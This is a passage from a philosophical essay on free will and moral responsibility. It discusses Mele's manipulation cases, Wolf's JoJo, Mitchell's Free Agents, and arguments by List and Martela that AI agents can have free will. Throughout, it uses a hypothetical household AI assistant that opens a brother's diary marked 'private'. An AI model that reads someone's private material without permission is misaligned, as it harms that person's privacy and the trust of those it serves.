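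Sally's case is a reason to require the right kind of history. The psychologists bypassed her ability to examine her values and decide whether to keep them. Diana bypassed no ability of Ernie's, because he didn't exist until she made him. The recipient argument uses the same reasoning to conclude that the girl's gene variant was not input to her mind. Someone who excuses Sally because her ability was bypassed therefore needs another reason to excuse Ernie. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) favors a positive condition, on which a responsible agent must have had a certain kind of past, not merely avoided a bad one. If the condition is growing up and learning to see oneself as open to praise and blame, Ernie could meet it.

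A language model could resemble either of them. After pretraining, a network can often continue a saint's sermon as readily as a murderer's confession, so it probably has no values of its own. Training it for the first time to be helpful would then be more like making Ernie's zygote, whereas retraining a finished, helpful assistant to be cruel would be more like what happened to Sally.

### JoJo

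A third reply is that what matters is whether an agent can respond to reasons now. The philosopher Susan Wolf holds, roughly, that a person is responsible if she can do the right thing for the right reasons. In 1987 she tested this idea with the case of JoJo, the favourite son of a cruel dictator. JoJo gets a special education, spends much of his time with his father and admires him. As an adult he sends people to prison or has them tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he thinks about his life, he wants to live that way. Wolf argues that he isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

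JoJo is a difficult case for a historical condition. He got his values as most children do, by watching and listening to a parent, and no surgeon replaced them. If we say that his father bypassed his judgement, we need to explain why an ordinary parent who teaches kindness to a three-year-old doesn't do the same. We could say that JoJo never had a chance to hear other views, but that changes the question from where his values came from to whether he could have corrected them.

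Wolf's condition is easier to apply to JoJo, but it also needs care. JoJo responds to many reasons. He will stop torturing a prisoner if he hears that the man's brother commands the army, but he can't treat the prisoner's pain as a reason to stop. It may be hard to know that he *can't*, though, since some children of cruel parents come to reject their parents' values. If a week with a prisoner's family would change his mind, then he has the ability but hasn't used it.

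Wolf's condition also treats good and bad acts differently. Mele imagines psychologists giving Chuck kind values like Sally's old ones, after which he does many charitable things. He now does the right thing for the right reasons, so by Wolf's condition he deserves praise. Many people would praise the psychologists instead. Anyone who agrees with them must accept that how Chuck got his values affects the praise he deserves.

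The two Iowa patients with early damage to the prefrontal cortex had a problem like JoJo's, though a milder one. Physical injury caused theirs, whereas JoJo learned his values from what his father said and did. If all that matters is which reasons a person can respond to now, this difference doesn't affect how much to blame them. It may affect what would help them, since someone who learned bad values might learn better ones, while treatment didn't help the Iowa woman.

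Wolf's condition also doesn't depend on who made the agent. To apply it, we would ask whether the family's assistant would have closed the diary if it had read "private" on the first page, and whether it would have done so out of regard for the brother or only because of a rule about that word. The second question is much harder to answer.

### Organisms as causes

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that living things are causes in their own right. In his 2023 book *Free Agents*, he argues that the laws of physics don't fix every detail of what happens next, which leaves room for the way an organism is organised to make a difference. A bacterium that swims towards food does so for a reason, because food helps it stay alive. In animals with brains, behaviour depends on what a pattern of nerve activity means to the animal, not on the exact position of every particle. Mitchell concludes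 that the whole animal acts, and that its ancestors and surroundings don't act through it.

This is a good answer to anyone who says evolution was the real source of the girl's acts. Evolution may explain why she is curious, but she was the one curious about the diary. The argument doesn't answer Strawson, because showing that she caused an act doesn't show that she made herself, and Mitchell doesn't claim that anyone starts from nothing.

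Mitchell's idea that a whole system, and not only its smallest parts, can be a cause could also be true of a computer. His idea that an organism acts to keep itself alive separates organisms from machines more clearly, because a language model doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. It is less clear why this difference should make an organism more the source of its acts. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting and drawing up wax, but it isn't an agent. A woman who gives her life to save a child acts against her own survival, and she is as much the source of that act as anyone could be. Mitchell could say that she cares about the child only because she belongs to a species whose members had to survive. But that is a claim about where her purposes came from, and we have seen that origins alone don't settle who is the source of an act.

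### Do AI systems have free will?

Some philosophers have recently argued that AI systems can have free will. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for it. The system must pursue goals based on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must control what it does. List doesn't require the system to have controlled everything that formed its character, because courts don't require that of defendants.

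List uses two tests for control. Suppose the assistant opened the diary to find out the brother's birthday. It controlled the act if it would not have opened the diary without that aim, and would still have opened it with that aim in slightly different circumstances. A programmer might object that the computer's exact state allowed only one outcome. List replies that alternatives need to exist only at the level at which we describe choices. The assistant's aims and beliefs may leave several actions possible, even when the state of every circuit allows only one.

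List proposes that a system has free will only if we can explain it better by treating it as a chooser. This excludes a thermostat. He also excludes a chess program, because we can describe it as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. But he admits in a note that if we need the program's goal to state the rule, the description may still involve choice. A critic could also object that his proposal makes free will depend on how good we are at explaining things. List can answer that a useful explanation is only evidence of a real ability, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

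Another objection is that most AI systems act only when somebody prompts them, so a person is always involved in what they do. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time. This seems right, since if the girl slept until somebody asked her a question, she would still be the one who answered it. But a system that never starts anything depends on others for its chances to act, which is a difference in the input it receives while running.

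Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies similar conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. According to Neuroscience News, he examined Voyager, which sets itself tasks in the video game Minecraft, and a fictional drone. He found that such agents meet all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Voyager is the better evidence, because the drone can show only how a machine of that description would be classified.

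The Neuroscience News summary adds that moral accountability may shift from developers to AI agents. That does not follow from List's account, because he holds that free will isn't enough for moral responsibility. An agent must also be capable of moral thought, and List doubts that other animals are, although they can have free will. Even if an AI agent were responsible, its developers would be no less responsible, just as Diana would be no less responsible if we decided that Ernie was too.

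*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List for conflating different levels of freedom. It argues that current AI systems can pursue fixed ends but can't revise their ultimate goals. It also cites a study in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. The study is evidence of how people use the term, but List's definition doesn't require consciousness, and the study can't show that what he defines isn't real.

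The point about goals is more serious. A person can give up an ambition she has had for years, whereas it is usually developers who change a model's goals, by retraining it. But Strawson's regress applies here too. If the girl stops wanting to win and starts wanting to be kind, she does so because of something else she already cares about. People can't revise all their goals at once either, because they would have nothing left to guide them. If we require only that an agent can revise some goals in the light of others, the difference between people and machines may be one of degree, and a future machine could meet the requirement.

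### The same assistant by accident

We can sort these differences by imagining a lightning strike that happens to leave a computer's memory in exactly the same state as the family's assistant. No company made this second assistant, nobody chose its values and it never read any training text. This removes all the differences that concern past input. It also removes one sense of "purpose", because nobody made the second assistant *for* anything.

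But it would still open the diary in the same circumstances. It would still not need to act to keep existing, and it would be no more or less able than before to revise its goals, or to stop because the brother would mind. These differences concern its present aims, its self-maintenance and its sensitivity to reasons. Someone who excuses Sally will say that history also matters to blame. That may be right, but it applies to people as much as to machines.
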